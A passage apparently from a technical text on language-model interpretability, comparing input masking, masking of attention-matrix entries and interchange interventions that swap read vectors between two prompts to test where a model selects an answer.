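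The masking tests above replace parts of the input, so they measure both kinds of influence together. They can show that a ranking of tokens is good, but not that the matrix correctly explains it. Bick and colleagues mask the matrix entries themselves, which is a better way to test whether a particular connection carries the answer. Such a test can also show that the model doesn't need the tested entries, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

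Setting an entry to zero can also put later layers in a state that did not occur in training, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect that disruption. An interchange intervention reduces this risk by using an activation from another real text. For the prompt with the two numbers, one could take the read vector at the answer position from the run on the "determined-consignment" question and insert it into the run on the "itchy-obligation" question, then do the reverse. If swapping the vectors swaps the answers whenever the model normally gets both questions right, that layer uses the read vector to select the number. If the two read vectors are almost the same when the model gets one question wrong, the error probably arose when the model formed its query, before the match.
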